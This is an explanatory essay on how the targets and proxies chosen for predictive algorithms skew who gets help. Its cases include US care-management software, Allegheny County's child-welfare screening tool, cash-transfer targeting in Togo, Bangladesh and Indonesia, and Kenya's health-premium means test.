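Obermeyer and colleagues contacted the manufacturer after finishing their analysis. The company repeated the analysis on 3,695,943 insured patients across the country and found the same result. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. The researchers and the company then kept the data and the training method but changed the target to an index that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84 per cent, to 7,758 conditions. They then began an unpaid collaboration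 to develop better health measures for a future version.

*Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias* recounts that in 2020 Congress asked the federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality to review healthcare algorithms based on race and ethnicity, and that the agency asked the public for evidence. Congress's request more clearly covers a kidney-function formula that explicitly adjusted for race than the care-management software, which did not use race but still put Black patients at a disadvantage.

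Researchers have since tried to detect bad targets earlier. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) presents AEquity, a method that measures how well a model can learn about each group from a small sample. To test it on the care-management problem, its developers drew a sample of 1,024 patients, balanced by race, and compared total costs, avoidable costs and chronic conditions as targets. They report that this sample was large enough to identify the least biased of the three. A hospital could run such a check before paying for a full model, but it would help only if someone had already included a better target in the comparison.

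### Removal from home as a proxy for harm

People in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who suspect that parents are neglecting a child can phone a hotline, where a call screener decides whether the county should investigate. Since August 2016, screeners have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool to help them decide. State law requires the county to investigate allegations of abuse or severe neglect, so the tool covers less severe reports. These made up 79 per cent of referrals in 2017, according to the county's *Impact Evaluation of a Predictive Risk Modeling Tool* (2019).

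An investigation can bring a family help, but it can also end with the county taking the children away. A parent wrongly given a high score faces that investigation, which is a different kind of harm from a patient missing an offer of extra care because their score was too low.

The county wants to know which children are in danger, but official records miss much of the harm done to children. They do include foster care placements, so the tool estimates the probability that the county will remove a child from home within two years of the report. It converts this probability into a score from 1 to 20, with each score covering about 5 per cent of the past cases used to develop the tool. If anyone in the household scores 18 or more and the report involves a child under 16, the county investigates unless a supervisor overrides the rule.

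The first version also predicted whether someone would report the family again. Later versions dropped that target because high scores could reflect things other than serious abuse and neglect, as the Allegheny County Department of Human Services (2024) explains in *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare*. For example, a neighbour with a grudge can report a family repeatedly. Removal is much more serious than a report, but it is still a decision by the authorities. If caseworkers remove children more readily from poor or disabled parents than from other parents who behave the same way, a model that predicts removal accurately will give poor and disabled parents higher scores.

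The county defended its use of disability data by telling the Associated Press that such data "is predictive of the outcomes", as Ho and Burke (2023) report in *An AI Algorithm Designed for Child Welfare*. The outcomes it refers to are removals. Traci LaLiberte, an expert on child welfare and disability, says that disabled parents are overrepresented in the system although there is no evidence that they harm their children more often (*Here's How an AI Tool May Flag Parents with Disabilities*, Youth Today, 2023). If she is right, disability could help predict removal without helping to predict harm.

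Some critics also object to predicting risk at all. *The Promises and Perils of Using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) reviews research on child-welfare algorithms and finds that researchers consistently criticize them for focusing on families' problems and ignoring their strengths. One study it cites found tools that used how cooperative parents were with caseworkers to predict maltreatment, when the agency could have examined whether its own help worked.

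### The values in Allegheny's design

The county gave data and model weights to researchers from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and the Human Rights Data Analysis Group. *The Devil is in the Details* (Gerchick et al., 2023) uses them to audit the version in use in 2021 and identifies three value choices that the developers had presented largely as technical ones.

They call one of these "risky by association". The model scores each child, but the screener sees only the household's highest score or a single label based partly on it. If three siblings score 5, 10 and 18, the whole family counts as high risk, even when the report concerns the child who scores 5. Under this rule, 33 per cent of Black households in the development data would have been labelled high risk, compared with 20 per cent of other households, a gap that household size does not explain.

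Another assumption is that more data is better. The model used juvenile probation records, which covered 27 per cent of reports about Black households and 9 per cent of the rest. When Gerchick and colleagues retrained the model without those records, its AUC barely changed, from 0.739 to 0.737. (The AUC is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen child who was later removed from home above one who was not.) Contact with public mental health services could add up to three points to a child's score, but removing that information also barely changed the model's accuracy.

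They call the last one "marked in perpetuity". Some variables record whether a household member has ever been in the county jail or ever qualified for certain public benefits, and a family can't change that by behaving differently now. Dropping these variables again left the AUC at 0.737. Among reports involving five or more people, the gap between Black and other households in recommended investigations fell only from 17.4 to 15.6 percentage points. Removing a few objectionable inputs does little to close such a gap if the target itself reflects unequal treatment.

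The same developers left out criminal history and postcodes in Los Angeles after the community raised concerns about racial bias, but kept using them around Pittsburgh, Youth Today reports. They described the cut-off for choosing variables in the first Allegheny version as "rather arbitrary". Statisticians have to set a cut-off somewhere, but where they set it can determine whether a mother's psychiatric history counts against her.

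Gerchick and colleagues twice asked the county for comment before publication and got no response, and the county's spokesman did not answer the Associated Press's detailed questions about their criticisms. Erin Dalton, then the department's director, defended the tool by arguing that workers should not have to make as many as 16,000 of these decisions a year with "incredibly imperfect information", according to WHYY's *An Algorithm That Screens for Child Neglect Raises Concerns* (2022). The county also points out that staff can override the score, and it has removed some variables over the years. In its *Response to Ethical Analysis* (2017), the county agreed with the ethicists it had commissioned that not using such an accurate tool would itself raise ethical problems. The strength of that argument depends on the choice of target, because the tool was largely accurate at predicting what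 the child welfare system would do to a family.

Staff resist the scores to some extent. Earlier research on Allegheny found that call screeners' judgement made the racial gap smaller than it would have been if they had strictly followed the tool. *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* (Wildeman, 2026) used transcripts of caseworkers' discussions to study how they use such tools. Caseworkers ignored middling scores, paid attention to very high and very low ones, and seldom changed a decision to match the score.

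In early 2023 the Justice Department's civil rights lawyers were investigating whether the tool discriminated against disabled parents. The county was still using it in October 2026, according to its web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*. That page describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm within two years". The county human services department's analytics page describes it as the likelihood of a foster care placement, and another version of the main page describes it as the likelihood of future involvement in child welfare. These are three different outcomes, and a screener who believes the score predicts harm may give it more weight than one who knows it predicts foster care placement.

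### Testing a proposed target

Suppose four patients are competing for two places in a care programme. Patients who live near a clinic cost $1,000 per illness. Patients who live far away are just as ill but see doctors less, so they cost only $600 per illness.

| Patient | Lives | Illnesses | Next year's cost | Rank by illness | Rank by cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Esther | Far | 6 | $3,600 | **1** | 3 |
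| Farid | Near | 5 | $5,000 | **2** | **1** |
| Grace | Near | 4 | $4,000 | 3 | **2** |
| Hugo | Far | 3 | $1,800 | 4 | 4 |

Esther is the sickest of the four, but a model that predicts cost perfectly leaves her out. In general, if the records capture a fraction r of one group's need and all of everyone else's, a member of that group has to be 1/r times as needy as someone outside it to get the same rank. Here r is 0.6, so Esther would have to have seven illnesses to rank above Grace, who has four.

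Extra data can make this worse. If half the patients at every level of illness live far away, a model given only the number of illnesses will predict $800 per illness and rank all four patients correctly. Adding where people live makes its cost predictions exact but drops Esther to third. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2024) uses the care-management case to study the choice of inputs when the target is biased.

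An agency can catch the error by comparing the target with an independent measure of the real goal. For the hospital, the independent measures were blood tests and blood pressure readings. A poverty programme can use a survey that visits a random sample of homes. In Allegheny, hospital treatment for injuries would be a partial check, since a caseworker doesn't decide whether a child has a broken arm. The county's *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* methodology report (2019) classifies such injuries in an appendix. But injuries are a poor measure of neglect, which is the concern in much of the tool's caseload.

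An analyst has to compare people from different groups who have the same score. For the four patients, that means comparing how ill the distant and nearby patients are when their predicted cost is about $4,000. Race and distance are only two possible groupings, and the analyst has to guess which others matter, such as language, disability or whether someone lives alone.

It also matters whose past decisions produced the record. A medical bill exists because a patient sought care, a doctor ordered it and an insurer paid. A child's removal follows decisions by the hotline caller, the screener, the investigator and usually a judge. When the agency that will use the score also made some of those decisions, it can end up training a model to imitate its own decisions. Gerchick and colleagues point out that this can become a feedback loop, because the tool influences who gets investigated and therefore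 which removals appear in later data. Allegheny hides the score from the investigator, which weakens the loop but doesn't break it, because the score has already helped determine which families get investigated.

Human decisions affect most targets, so an agency that rejected every affected target would have few left. Even a count of chronic conditions depends on doctors having diagnosed them, so people who rarely see a doctor may be sicker than their records show. When no measure is free of this influence, an agency can train models on several plausible targets and compare the lists of people each would select. If the lists differ a lot but the models are about equally accurate, someone responsible for the programme should choose between them, knowing who gains and loses a place under each.

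## Choosing a definition of poverty for cash transfers

An official who promises cash to the poorest households has to decide what "poorest" means. Suppose a couple with four children spends $240 a month and a widow who lives alone spends $50. The family is poorer per person, spending $40 to the widow's $50. But if the official counts each child as half an adult, because children need less, the family counts as four adults spending $60 each, and the widow is poorer. Bangladesh's statistics bureau divides a household's spending by the number of people in it, while the researchers who worked on Togo's emergency cash programme adjusted for children.

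A programme could also define poverty by what people own, how far their income has just fallen, or what their neighbours think of their situation. Economists usually prefer consumption, the value of what a household eats, buys and uses, partly because most workers in poor countries have no payslips to prove their income. But consumption takes a long time to measure. In Togo, interviewers asked about more than 200 items and spent about three hours with each household. Ministries can't do that for every applicant, so they predict consumption instead.

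### How a proxy means test works

The usual tool is the proxy means test, which takes five steps:

1. Interviewers measure the consumption of a few thousand households and record traits such as family size, roof material and possessions.
2. Statisticians run a regression, which finds the weight for each trait that brings the weighted sum as close as possible to measured consumption.
3. Enumerators visit every household that might qualify and record only the traits.
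4. Software adds up the weights to give each household a score, which is its predicted consumption.
5. Officials pay everyone below a cut-off, or start with the lowest score and stop when the money runs out.

Here is a much shorter formula than a real one, with invented weights:

ln(monthly consumption per person) = 4.2 − 0.12 × people + 0.25 × metal roof + 0.30 × motorbike

If neither household has a metal roof or a motorbike, the formula predicts $32 per person for the family of six and $59 for the widow. With a cut-off of $35, the family gets the grant. If the family had installed a metal roof last year, its prediction would be $42 and it would get nothing, even if it now ate less to pay for the roof. If the widow's son stopped sending her money and she started skipping meals, her prediction would still be $59, because none of her recorded traits would have changed.

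Margaret Grosh and Judy Baker, World Bank economists, set out and tested the method in *Proxy Means Tests for Targeting Social Programs* (1995). Large cash programmes in Mexico and Colombia later used it, and Kenya now sets health premiums with a similar formula. *Targeting accuracy and impact of a community-identified waiver card scheme*, a paper on health fees in Afghanistan, notes that some agencies skip the regression and instead add up the traits or let experts choose the weights.

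The case for the method is that a family can hide its income from a government surveyor more easily than its roof, and that the same rule applies to everyone. Alatas, Banerjee and colleagues (2012), in *Targeting the Poor*, also give the standard case against it. A family may fall into poverty because a member is too ill to work, but if it still has a large house, the formula may class it as not poor. The predictions are also rough. Togo's national formula explained 48 per cent of the variation in consumption, which is typical, but a version built for rural areas explained only 17 per cent. (Regression also pulls predictions towards the average, so the poorest tend to look better off than they are.)

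Critics often cite a 2020 review by Stephen Kidd and Diloá Athias. Nowak (2026) reports in *AllotNet* that none of the 42 poverty-targeted schemes the review covered, in 25 countries, had an exclusion error below 44 per cent. That is a bad record, but a minister can't tell from it whether another way of choosing people would do better with the same money. Trials in Togo, Bangladesh and Indonesia have compared some of the alternatives directly.

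### Three rules in one year in Togo

Togo's government launched Novissi ("solidarity" in Ewé) on 8 April 2020, a month after the country's first Covid-19 cases. The government had no register of poor households and no time to build one. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, *Nature*, 2022) describes how eligibility changed over the year.

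| Start | Who qualified | Reason | People paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2020 | Informal workers registered to vote in Greater Lomé | Lockdown had stopped their work | About 510,000 |
| Summer 2020 | Everyone registered to vote in Soudou canton | A local outbreak | About 5,800 |
| November 2020 | People with the lowest predicted living standards in the 100 poorest cantons | Poverty | 60,000 planned |

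The government set the aim in both phases. For the first payments, it used the occupations listed in a voter register updated in late 2019. For the rural phase, it worked with GiveDirectly, the charity behind the Kenyan grants, and asked that payments go to the poorest people in the poorest cantons. It chose to target 100 of the 397 cantons so that the payments would reach the poorest villages without being concentrated in a few regions. The researchers then had to turn "poorest" into a measure that software could rank by.

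They used published wealth estimates, based on satellite images, to find the cantons. To rank people within the cantons, they used mobile phone records, on the theory that rich and poor people use phones differently. To train a model, they needed a sample of people whose phone records and living standards were both known. The pandemic made long interviews at home impractical, so in September 2020 interviewers phoned subscribers who appeared to live in the eligible cantons. The 8,915 completed interviews took about 40 minutes each and covered possessions and family members but not consumption.

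The researchers converted the answers into predicted consumption using a 12-trait proxy means test, fitted to a national consumption survey from 2018 and 2019. They then matched each respondent to records from the two phone companies and calculated about a thousand measures of phone use, such as how many people someone called, how much they called at night and how they used mobile money. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the proxy means test score from those measures, then used it to score every subscriber on the network. The model's target was therefore itself an estimate of consumption. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.41 with the test scores, where 1 would be perfect.

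The programme could afford to pay 29 per cent of the people who registered. Aiken and colleagues simulated how many of the poorest 29 per cent each method would have missed. They also simulated a nationwide programme, using the phone records and measured consumption they had for 4,171 households from the earlier survey.

| Method | Missed in the 100 cantons (poverty judged by proxy means test) | Missed nationwide (poverty judged by consumption) |
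|---|---|---|
| Phone model | **53%** | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Informal workers, as in April 2020 | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Proxy means test with a full, up-to-date registry | Not tested | **37%** |

Targeting by phone data clearly did better than targeting by geography in the rural phase. Nationwide, its advantage over choosing whole cantons shrank to two percentage points, and paying farm workers first, a rule villagers can understand and check, did slightly better than the phone model.

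The difference arose partly because the government had already limited the rural phase to poor places, so location was less useful for identifying who was poor. In *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, Jacobsen and Kohli (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a mathematical model, in which aiding whole areas works better than scoring individuals when budgets are small, data are expensive, average living standards are low, individual welfare is hard to predict and areas differ greatly.

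The government designed the rule for informal workers to reach people in the capital who had just lost their work, and the table doesn't measure how well it did so. It does show that the rule would have missed more of the poorest people in the rural cantons than a lottery, which would miss about 70 per cent. The same phone records might also have been used to find the government's target group. Aiken and colleagues suggest training a model to find the people whose consumption has fallen furthest after a crisis. A programme using such a model would pay a taxi driver whose fares had vanished ahead of a farmer who had always been poorer.

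The phone model missed 53 per cent of the surveyed phone users whom the proxy means test placed in the poorest 29 per cent. People often repeat this figure without its benchmark. Nowak, for example, describes it as the share of eligible households that the system excluded. Nobody measured consumption in those cantons, so nobody knows how many of the truly poorest people the model found.

It also leaves out everyone who dropped out before the model scored them. Recipients needed a voter card, a SIM card and access to a phone. In 2018 and 2019, 71 per cent of rural men owned a phone, compared with 33 per cent of rural women. Only about 40 per cent of eligible voters tried to register, and 28 per cent of those who tried never succeeded. The average registration took four attempts. Among phone users, the model was no more likely to miss poor women than poor men, but that does not help women without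 a phone. Households that gave interviewers no phone number were also poorer, consuming $1.75 a day per adult, compared with $2.56 for the rest.

### Cheap screening in Cox's Bazar

Some of the same researchers later tested phone targeting in southern Bangladesh, where they could compare it more fairly with the alternatives. GiveDirectly wanted to reach the poorest 21 per cent of households in three sub-districts of Cox's Bazar that host large numbers of Rohingya refugees. It used phone data to choose 22,000 households and sent each 30,000 taka (about $300) in five monthly payments starting in January 2024, according to the slides *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* by Blumenstock, Aiken and colleagues.

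For *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (2025), Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues listed 106,000 households and measured the consumption of 5,006 of them. They used that survey to build a proxy means test and a phone model. They also held meetings in 180 neighbourhoods, at each of which 12 to 25 residents ranked all the households in the neighbourhood. With the consent of the people surveyed, staff at the four phone companies ran the researchers' code, so the researchers never handled the raw records. The table applies the paper's results to a budget of $5 million and 100,000 households, roughly the size of the real programme. The costs and payments for meetings and a lottery follow from the paper's unit costs.

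| Method | Share of the poorest 21% found | Cost of screening | Payment per chosen household | Welfare gain, as a share of perfect targeting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | **52%** | $177,900 | $229 | **58.5%** |
| Phone model | 32% | $46,600 | $236 | 45.1% |
| Neighbourhood meetings | 26% | $252,300 | $226 | 38.8% |
| Lottery | 21% | None | $238 | 32.6% |

The phone model missed about two thirds of the households that GiveDirectly wanted to reach. It saved enough on home visits to add $7 to each payment, but that didn't make up for its mistakes. By the researchers' measure, a proxy means test would have been the better choice for this programme. The test was unusually cheap, at $1.25 per household screened, compared with a median of $4 in published studies. It was also close to a best case, because the team fitted it to a fresh survey of the same area and included any useful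 trait, even those that people could easily misreport.

Phone data become the better choice when a small budget has to cover many people, because every home visit costs money while scoring one more phone number costs almost nothing. With visits at $4 each, Aiken and colleagues find that phone data do more good in Bangladesh when the programme has less than $15 to spend per household screened. With the accuracy figures from Togo, that threshold rises to $51. Of 95 countries with data on their cash assistance budgets, 66 spend enough for the proxy means test to do more good under either threshold, 10 spend so little that phone data do more good under either, and 19 fall in between. Aid cuts could push more programmes towards phone data, the cheaper method. Official aid from rich countries fell by 23 per cent in 2025, according to Nowak.

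For Togo, the 2025 paper finds that phone data achieve 68.1 per cent of the gain from perfect targeting, slightly more than the 65.7 per cent for a proxy means test. The real lead may be larger, because the paper gives the cost of a visit in Togo as $4, but its total of $311,650 for screening 207,000 households can only be reached with the Bangladeshi price of $1.25. At $4, payments under the proxy means test would fall from $78 to about $69.

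All these comparisons depend on a welfare weight. The researchers set aversion to inequality, the ρ of the earlier formula, at 3, so a dollar given to one household counts eight times as much as a dollar given to a household that consumes twice as much. At a much higher ρ, finding the very poorest matters so much that the proxy means test performs better in Togo as well.

Households without phones made up 4 per cent of those surveyed in Cox's Bazar, and GiveDirectly's rules excluded them. Unlike in Togo, they were no poorer on average than other households, so excluding them did less damage to the programme's average results, but a destitute household without a phone still could not qualify. Among households with phones, the model tended to favour those that made fewer calls and had fewer social connections. Proxy means tests and phone models both become less accurate as their data age. Aiken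 and colleagues cite an estimate that a proxy means test loses 9 percentage points of accuracy each year.

### Letting neighbours decide in Indonesia

Villagers in Indonesia had already protested about who was on the lists for an emergency cash programme, and more than 2,000 village officials refused to take part because of the protests. The programme paid about $10 a month to 19.2 million households, chosen through neighbourhood leaders and a proxy means test. The World Bank estimated that it missed 47 per cent of the poor in 2005 and 2006.

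The government then worked with researchers on an experiment in 640 neighbourhoods across three provinces, which Alatas and colleagues describe. Each neighbourhood had about 54 households, and some of them would get a single payment of 30,000 rupiah, about $3. The researchers fixed the number of recipients in advance and randomly assigned each neighbourhood one of three methods:

- In 209 neighbourhoods, government enumerators recorded 49 indicators for each household and paid those with the lowest proxy means test scores.
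- In 214, residents met and ranked everyone. A facilitator held up cards with two households' names, asked which was better off, and pegged the cards along a string from "poorest" to "most well-off". He then placed the other cards one at a time.
- In 217, residents ranked everyone first, and enumerators then applied the proxy means test to the lowest-ranked households.

The researchers had measured each household's consumption in an earlier survey. They counted an error when a household living on less than about $2 a day got nothing, or one living on more got paid. The proxy means test misclassified 30 per cent of households, and the other two methods about 33 per cent. Most of the extra errors involved households near the $2 line. The meetings identified the very poorest at least as well as the proxy means test did. In simulations of a larger programme, the three methods reduced poverty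 by about the same amount. The meetings cost $65 per village, compared with $146 for the proxy means test.

Residents liked the meetings far more than the proxy means test. Complaint boxes in neighbourhoods that held meetings received about 60 per cent fewer complaints, and people there who saw the final list wanted fewer names added or removed. Under the proxy means test, 57 per cent of neighbourhood heads called the method appropriate, and the share was 38 percentage points higher where meetings were used.

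To test whether local leaders would steer the money to their relatives, the researchers restricted half of the meetings to a handful of people chosen by the neighbourhood head. The error rate hardly changed, and leaders and their families were less likely to be paid under community ranking than under the formula. But with only $3 at stake, leaders had little reason to risk their reputations, and a monthly pension might tempt them more.

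Some of the meetings' mistakes came from fatigue. The facilitators drew the cards in random order, and residents judged the first few households more accurately than those that came up later. But fatigue doesn't explain the whole pattern. Before the experiment, interviewers had privately asked residents to rank some of their neighbours and to rate their own poverty. The meetings' lists matched consumption less well than the formula's lists did, but they matched those private views much better. Holding meetings in the daytime brought in more women without changing the results, so the views seem to have been widely shared.

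The residents' rankings contained information about their neighbours' consumption that the 49 indicators missed. But they also judged poverty by more than consumption. When two households consumed the same amount, residents tended to consider a widow's household poorer, and they gave more weight to whether a household could earn a living.

### Mistake or another objective

Whether the residents were wrong to rank the widow first depends on the programme's aim. They misallocated a grant if the aim was to raise current consumption among those who consume least, but if it was to protect people who can't earn their way out of hardship, the survey measured the wrong thing. When residents misrank a household because they are tired, that is a mistake under either aim.

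A different objective doesn't explain every bad result. The meetings in Cox's Bazar, Bangladesh, also favoured widows and widowers, but they found barely more of the poorest households than a lottery would have. Their rankings matched people's own sense of how poor they were only slightly better than they matched consumption, and Aiken and colleagues conclude that this difference doesn't account for the meetings' weak performance. They found no evidence that residents had shut out ethnic minorities or isolated households, though such exclusion, where it happens, is another reason to distrust a village's judgement.

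Yet residents of Cox's Bazar preferred the meetings. In a survey of 1,100 households in October 2024, they were 35 percentage points more likely to call the meetings fair than to call the phone method fair, although the meetings had handed out about $9 per household and the phone method $300. The comparison is imperfect because the phone payments came earlier and nobody had explained to residents how the phone method worked, though few people can judge a selection fair if they don't know how it was made.

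A ministry can use consumption to compare households across villages, whereas a community meeting only ranks households within one neighbourhood. In Indonesia, the researchers gave every neighbourhood a fixed number of grants under all three methods. If they had let the proxy means test move grants between neighbourhoods, its lead would have grown from 3 to 6 percentage points. A government could therefore use consumption to divide the budget between places and let residents choose recipients within them. If it thinks residents are right about widows, it could instead give widowhood extra weight in the formula, but it would have to defend that choice in public.

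Applicants to Jordan's Takaful programme had no meeting where they could raise such disagreements. The programme, which the World Bank helps to fund, ranked families by poverty using 57 indicators, including how much water and electricity they used. Human Rights Watch argued in *Automated Neglect* (2023) that these were poor guides to hardship. Some families believed that an old car they needed to get to work had counted against them. Jordanian women married to foreigners could also lose out, because household size affected the ranking and their non-citizen husbands and children did not count. If the records of a family's electricity use and car are accurate, an appeal that only checks the facts will confirm the original decision.

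## Deciding which errors matter more: health premiums in Kenya

Kenya uses a proxy means test, a formula that predicts household income, to set health insurance premiums for households without a payslip. They owe the Social Health Authority, the state health insurer, 2.75 per cent of their predicted income. A household that lives on 12,000 shillings a month (about $92) owes 330 shillings if the prediction is accurate. If the formula predicts twice that income, the household owes 660, and if it can't pay, a hospital may turn its members away or bill them for the full cost of treatment.

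Any formula that estimates incomes will overcharge some poor households (exclusion errors) and undercharge some better-off ones (inclusion errors), so somebody has to decide which kind of error to tolerate. Unusually, someone who helped design Kenya's system has described that decision on the record.

### A law passed in six weeks

Kenya's previous public insurer, the National Hospital Insurance Fund, deducted contributions from salaries and let everyone else join for a flat 500 shillings a month. Only about 17 per cent of the workforce is salaried, and by 2023 only about a quarter of Kenyans had any health cover. President William Ruto's government replaced the fund through the Social Health Insurance Act of 2023, which requires every Kenyan to register and every household to contribute.

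Zil Audi-Poquillon interviewed 48 people involved in this reform or in a similar one that failed in 2004, and summarises the findings in *Kenya's President Rushed Through Universal Health Reforms* (allAfrica, 2026). The president's office ran the process instead of the health ministry, parliament had three days for scrutiny instead of 14, and the law passed in six weeks. Groups that had blocked the earlier reform now had less reason to object. Employers, for example, didn't have to match their workers' contributions, a cost they had fought in 2004. That concession also reduced the money the new insurer could collect.

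The Act left the rate to the health minister, who set it in regulations in March 2024. Employees pay 2.75 per cent of gross salary, and other households pay 2.75 per cent of the income the means test predicts, with a minimum of 300 shillings a month. The minimum applies to any household with a monthly income below about 10,900 shillings, so a family living on 6,000 pays 5 per cent of its income even if the formula predicts that income correctly. The government is supposed to pay for households it classes as indigent.

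The official gazette printed the formula in mathematical notation without naming the traits it used. "It could as well have been written in ancient Egyptian," Brian Lishenga, who chairs an association of private hospitals, told reporters for an investigation published in The Elephant.

### Why the formula overcharges the poor

The formula is a linear regression that predicts the logarithm of consumption per person from 43 variables, including roof material, type of toilet and the sex of the household head. It has separate weights for urban and rural households. Its designers fitted it to a 2021 survey of about 17,000 households.

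A regression like this will overpredict for the poor and underpredict for the rich even if every survey answer is correct. Let y be the log of a household's true consumption, ȳ the average of y, and ŷ the prediction. Least squares chooses the weights that make the squared errors as small as possible, which leaves the errors uncorrelated with the predictions. (If they were correlated, adjusting the weights would shrink the errors further.) It follows that the covariance of ŷ and y equals the variance of ŷ. R², the share of variation that the model explains, is the variance of ŷ divided by the variance of y. So if an analyst plots predictions against true values and fits a straight line, its slope is:

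cov(ŷ, y) / var(y) = var(ŷ) / var(y) = R²

Now assume that the average prediction really does change in a straight line with the true value, as it does when the two have a joint normal distribution. Then:

E[ŷ | y] = ȳ + R²(y − ȳ)

On average, a household's predicted value is only R² times as far from the mean as its true value. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, estimates R² at 0.46 for rural households and 0.66 for urban ones. Households that are truly two standard deviations below the mean are therefore predicted, on average, to be only 0.92 standard deviations below it if they are rural and 1.32 if they are urban.

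Because the formula works in logarithms, these gaps multiply the premium. If one standard deviation were 0.6, an invented figure, the rural household's predicted consumption would be 1.9 times its true consumption, and the urban household's would be 1.5 times. Households equally far above the mean would pay about half of what they owe in rural areas and two thirds in urban areas. These are averages, so some poor households will get a correct bill or a low one.

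An official checking the formula could easily miss the overcharging, because households predicted to consume 12,000 shillings do consume about that much on average. It shows up only when someone sorts households by their true consumption, which nobody knows outside the survey.

Minimising squared error pulls predictions towards the average, and a statistician can undo this by dividing each prediction's distance from the mean by R². This makes predictions right on average for poor and rich alike, but it also multiplies the overall squared error by 1/R², which more than doubles it in rural areas. Many households near the middle would get bills that were far too high or far too low. So even the choice of least squares here favours households in the middle over those at the bottom.

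### Rebuilding the formula

In their investigation *Hiding Behind AI* (Mukami, Kirigia and colleagues, 2026), Africa Uncensored, Lighthouse Reports and the Guardian tested how this works for real households. Africa Uncensored asked the Authority for the variables and weights in August 2025 but got no answer until it complained to the Ombudsman, who ordered the Authority to respond. That November the Authority disclosed the survey, the variables and the equation, but not the weights.

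The reporters obtained the survey and estimated the weights themselves. They fitted the urban and rural regressions to 80 per cent of the households and compared predicted with measured consumption in the remaining 20 per cent. The reconstructed formula overestimated consumption for 80 per cent of the poorest households and predicted it correctly for 16 per cent. It underestimated consumption for more than 60 per cent of the wealthiest households. It failed to identify 39 per cent of the households that belonged in the poorest two fifths and more than half of those that belonged in the poorest quarter.

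One elderly couple in Murang'a County sometimes skipped meals because they didn't have enough food. The formula would still charge them more than two and a half times what they owed, because they had a covered toilet and a radio and the husband had done a year of vocational school. Poor households were more likely to be overcharged if they had electricity, lived in a better-off county or were headed by someone who had finished secondary school. These traits go with higher consumption on average, but a household can still be poor if its head finished secondary school and can find only farm work.

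Academics at three universities reviewed the reconstruction, according to Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026). The reconstruction may still differ from the live system, since the Authority could clean its data or adjust the predictions in ways it hasn't disclosed. Trained interviewers also collected the survey answers, whereas people registering for insurance describe themselves and may make mistakes or lie. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the general pattern is much less so, because any least-squares formula with an R² this far below 1 will produce it unless someone corrects for it afterwards.

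The reporters didn't compare the formula with other ways of finding the poor, one of which had already had discouraging results in Kenya. In 2020 and 2021 the old fund offered free cover to poor households, and many counties asked health volunteers and village elders to choose them. *Who Is Poor?*, a KEMRI-Wellcome Trust policy brief based on interviews in 2024, reports that local politicians used some of the places to reward supporters and that only 48 per cent of the 882,291 enrolled households completed biometric registration. Even so, people involved in that programme worried that the new means test would exclude poor families and overlook local ideas of poverty, according to *Poverty is a social issue, not a mathematical problem* by Maritim, Mbau and colleagues.

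### The decision to get the rich right

David Khaoya, a health economist, worked on the early design in 2023 at a consultancy that advised the health ministry with US aid money. He told the reporters that the designers knew the formula would misjudge both rich and poor people. They could try to classify the poor correctly and underestimate the incomes of the rich, or classify the rich correctly and overestimate the incomes of more poor people. He said the government chose to classify the rich correctly. He argued that a rich person who receives a low bill "will never own up", while a poor person who receives a high one can appeal.

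The table shows the trade-off for three invented households. The second column shows what each one owes, and the third shows its bill under a formula with an R² of 0.5 and an average prediction of 48,000 shillings. The last two columns show what happens if officials scale every prediction down or up.

| True monthly income | Premium owed | Bill from the formula | Bill if officials halve predictions | Bill if officials raise predictions by half |
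|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | 330 | 660 | **330** | 990 |
| 48,000 | 1,320 | **1,320** | 660 | 1,980 |
| 192,000 | 5,280 | 2,640 | 1,320 | 3,960 |
| Total | 6,930 | 4,620 | 2,310 | **6,930** |

Halving the predictions gives the poorest household the right bill, but the insurer collects only a third of what the three households owe. Raising the original predictions by half brings in the full amount, but the poorest household then pays three times what it owes and the richest still pays too little. Better information about the households could reduce both overcharging and undercharging, but scaling every prediction by the same factor reduces one only by increasing the other.

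An engineer who helped build the model recalled the government asking for something like the last column. As estimates of the system's revenue came in, officials asked whether it could have a "higher yield". The investigation does not establish whether anyone changed the model in response.

It is also unclear how the choice Khaoya describes entered the formula. The equation the Authority disclosed is ordinary least squares, which penalises errors in both directions equally. The reconstruction undercharges most of the wealthiest households, so if officials accepted overcharging the poor to make the rich pay the right amount, they don't seem to have achieved that aim.

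The consultancy IDinsight, which the Authority had hired to evaluate the model, called it "inequitable, particularly for low-income households" in a final report delivered at the end of September 2024, days before the launch. The survey contained too many middle-income households and very few from the poorest areas, and several economic shocks had hit Kenyans since interviewers collected the data. Because no newer national survey was available, IDinsight advised the government to focus on managing the risks in the short term and to give people a way to contest their predictions.

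IDinsight also proposed changing the model to sort households first into low, middle and high incomes and then into narrower bands, with some fixed rules added. For example, a household whose head was retired or out of work would go into the band from 5,000 to 10,000 shillings. IDinsight expected predictions for low-income households to improve by 7 per cent but would not guarantee that the model would improve overall.

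When the reporters tried these changes, the share of low-income households in the correct band fell from 54 to 47 per cent. Their test may be unfair to IDinsight, because it used the 2021 survey, while IDinsight had collected newer data and was trying to fit the model to 2024. This may not matter in practice, since the Authority told the reporters in November 2025 that it was still using the original regression.

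Other warnings are harder to check because they come from unnamed sources. One source said that the International Labour Organization and the World Bank had both cautioned that the method would handle irregular earnings poorly. Another described resistance inside the health ministry and said that the system "was bulldozed through".

### Whether appeals can correct the errors

Khaoya is surely right that few wealthy people will ask for a higher bill. But his argument also depends on a poor household realising that its bill is too high, appealing, proving its case and winning before anyone falls ill. Suppose the formula overcharges 80 of the 100 poorest households in a district. If half of them realise it, half of those appeal and half of the appeals succeed, 70 households will still be overcharged.

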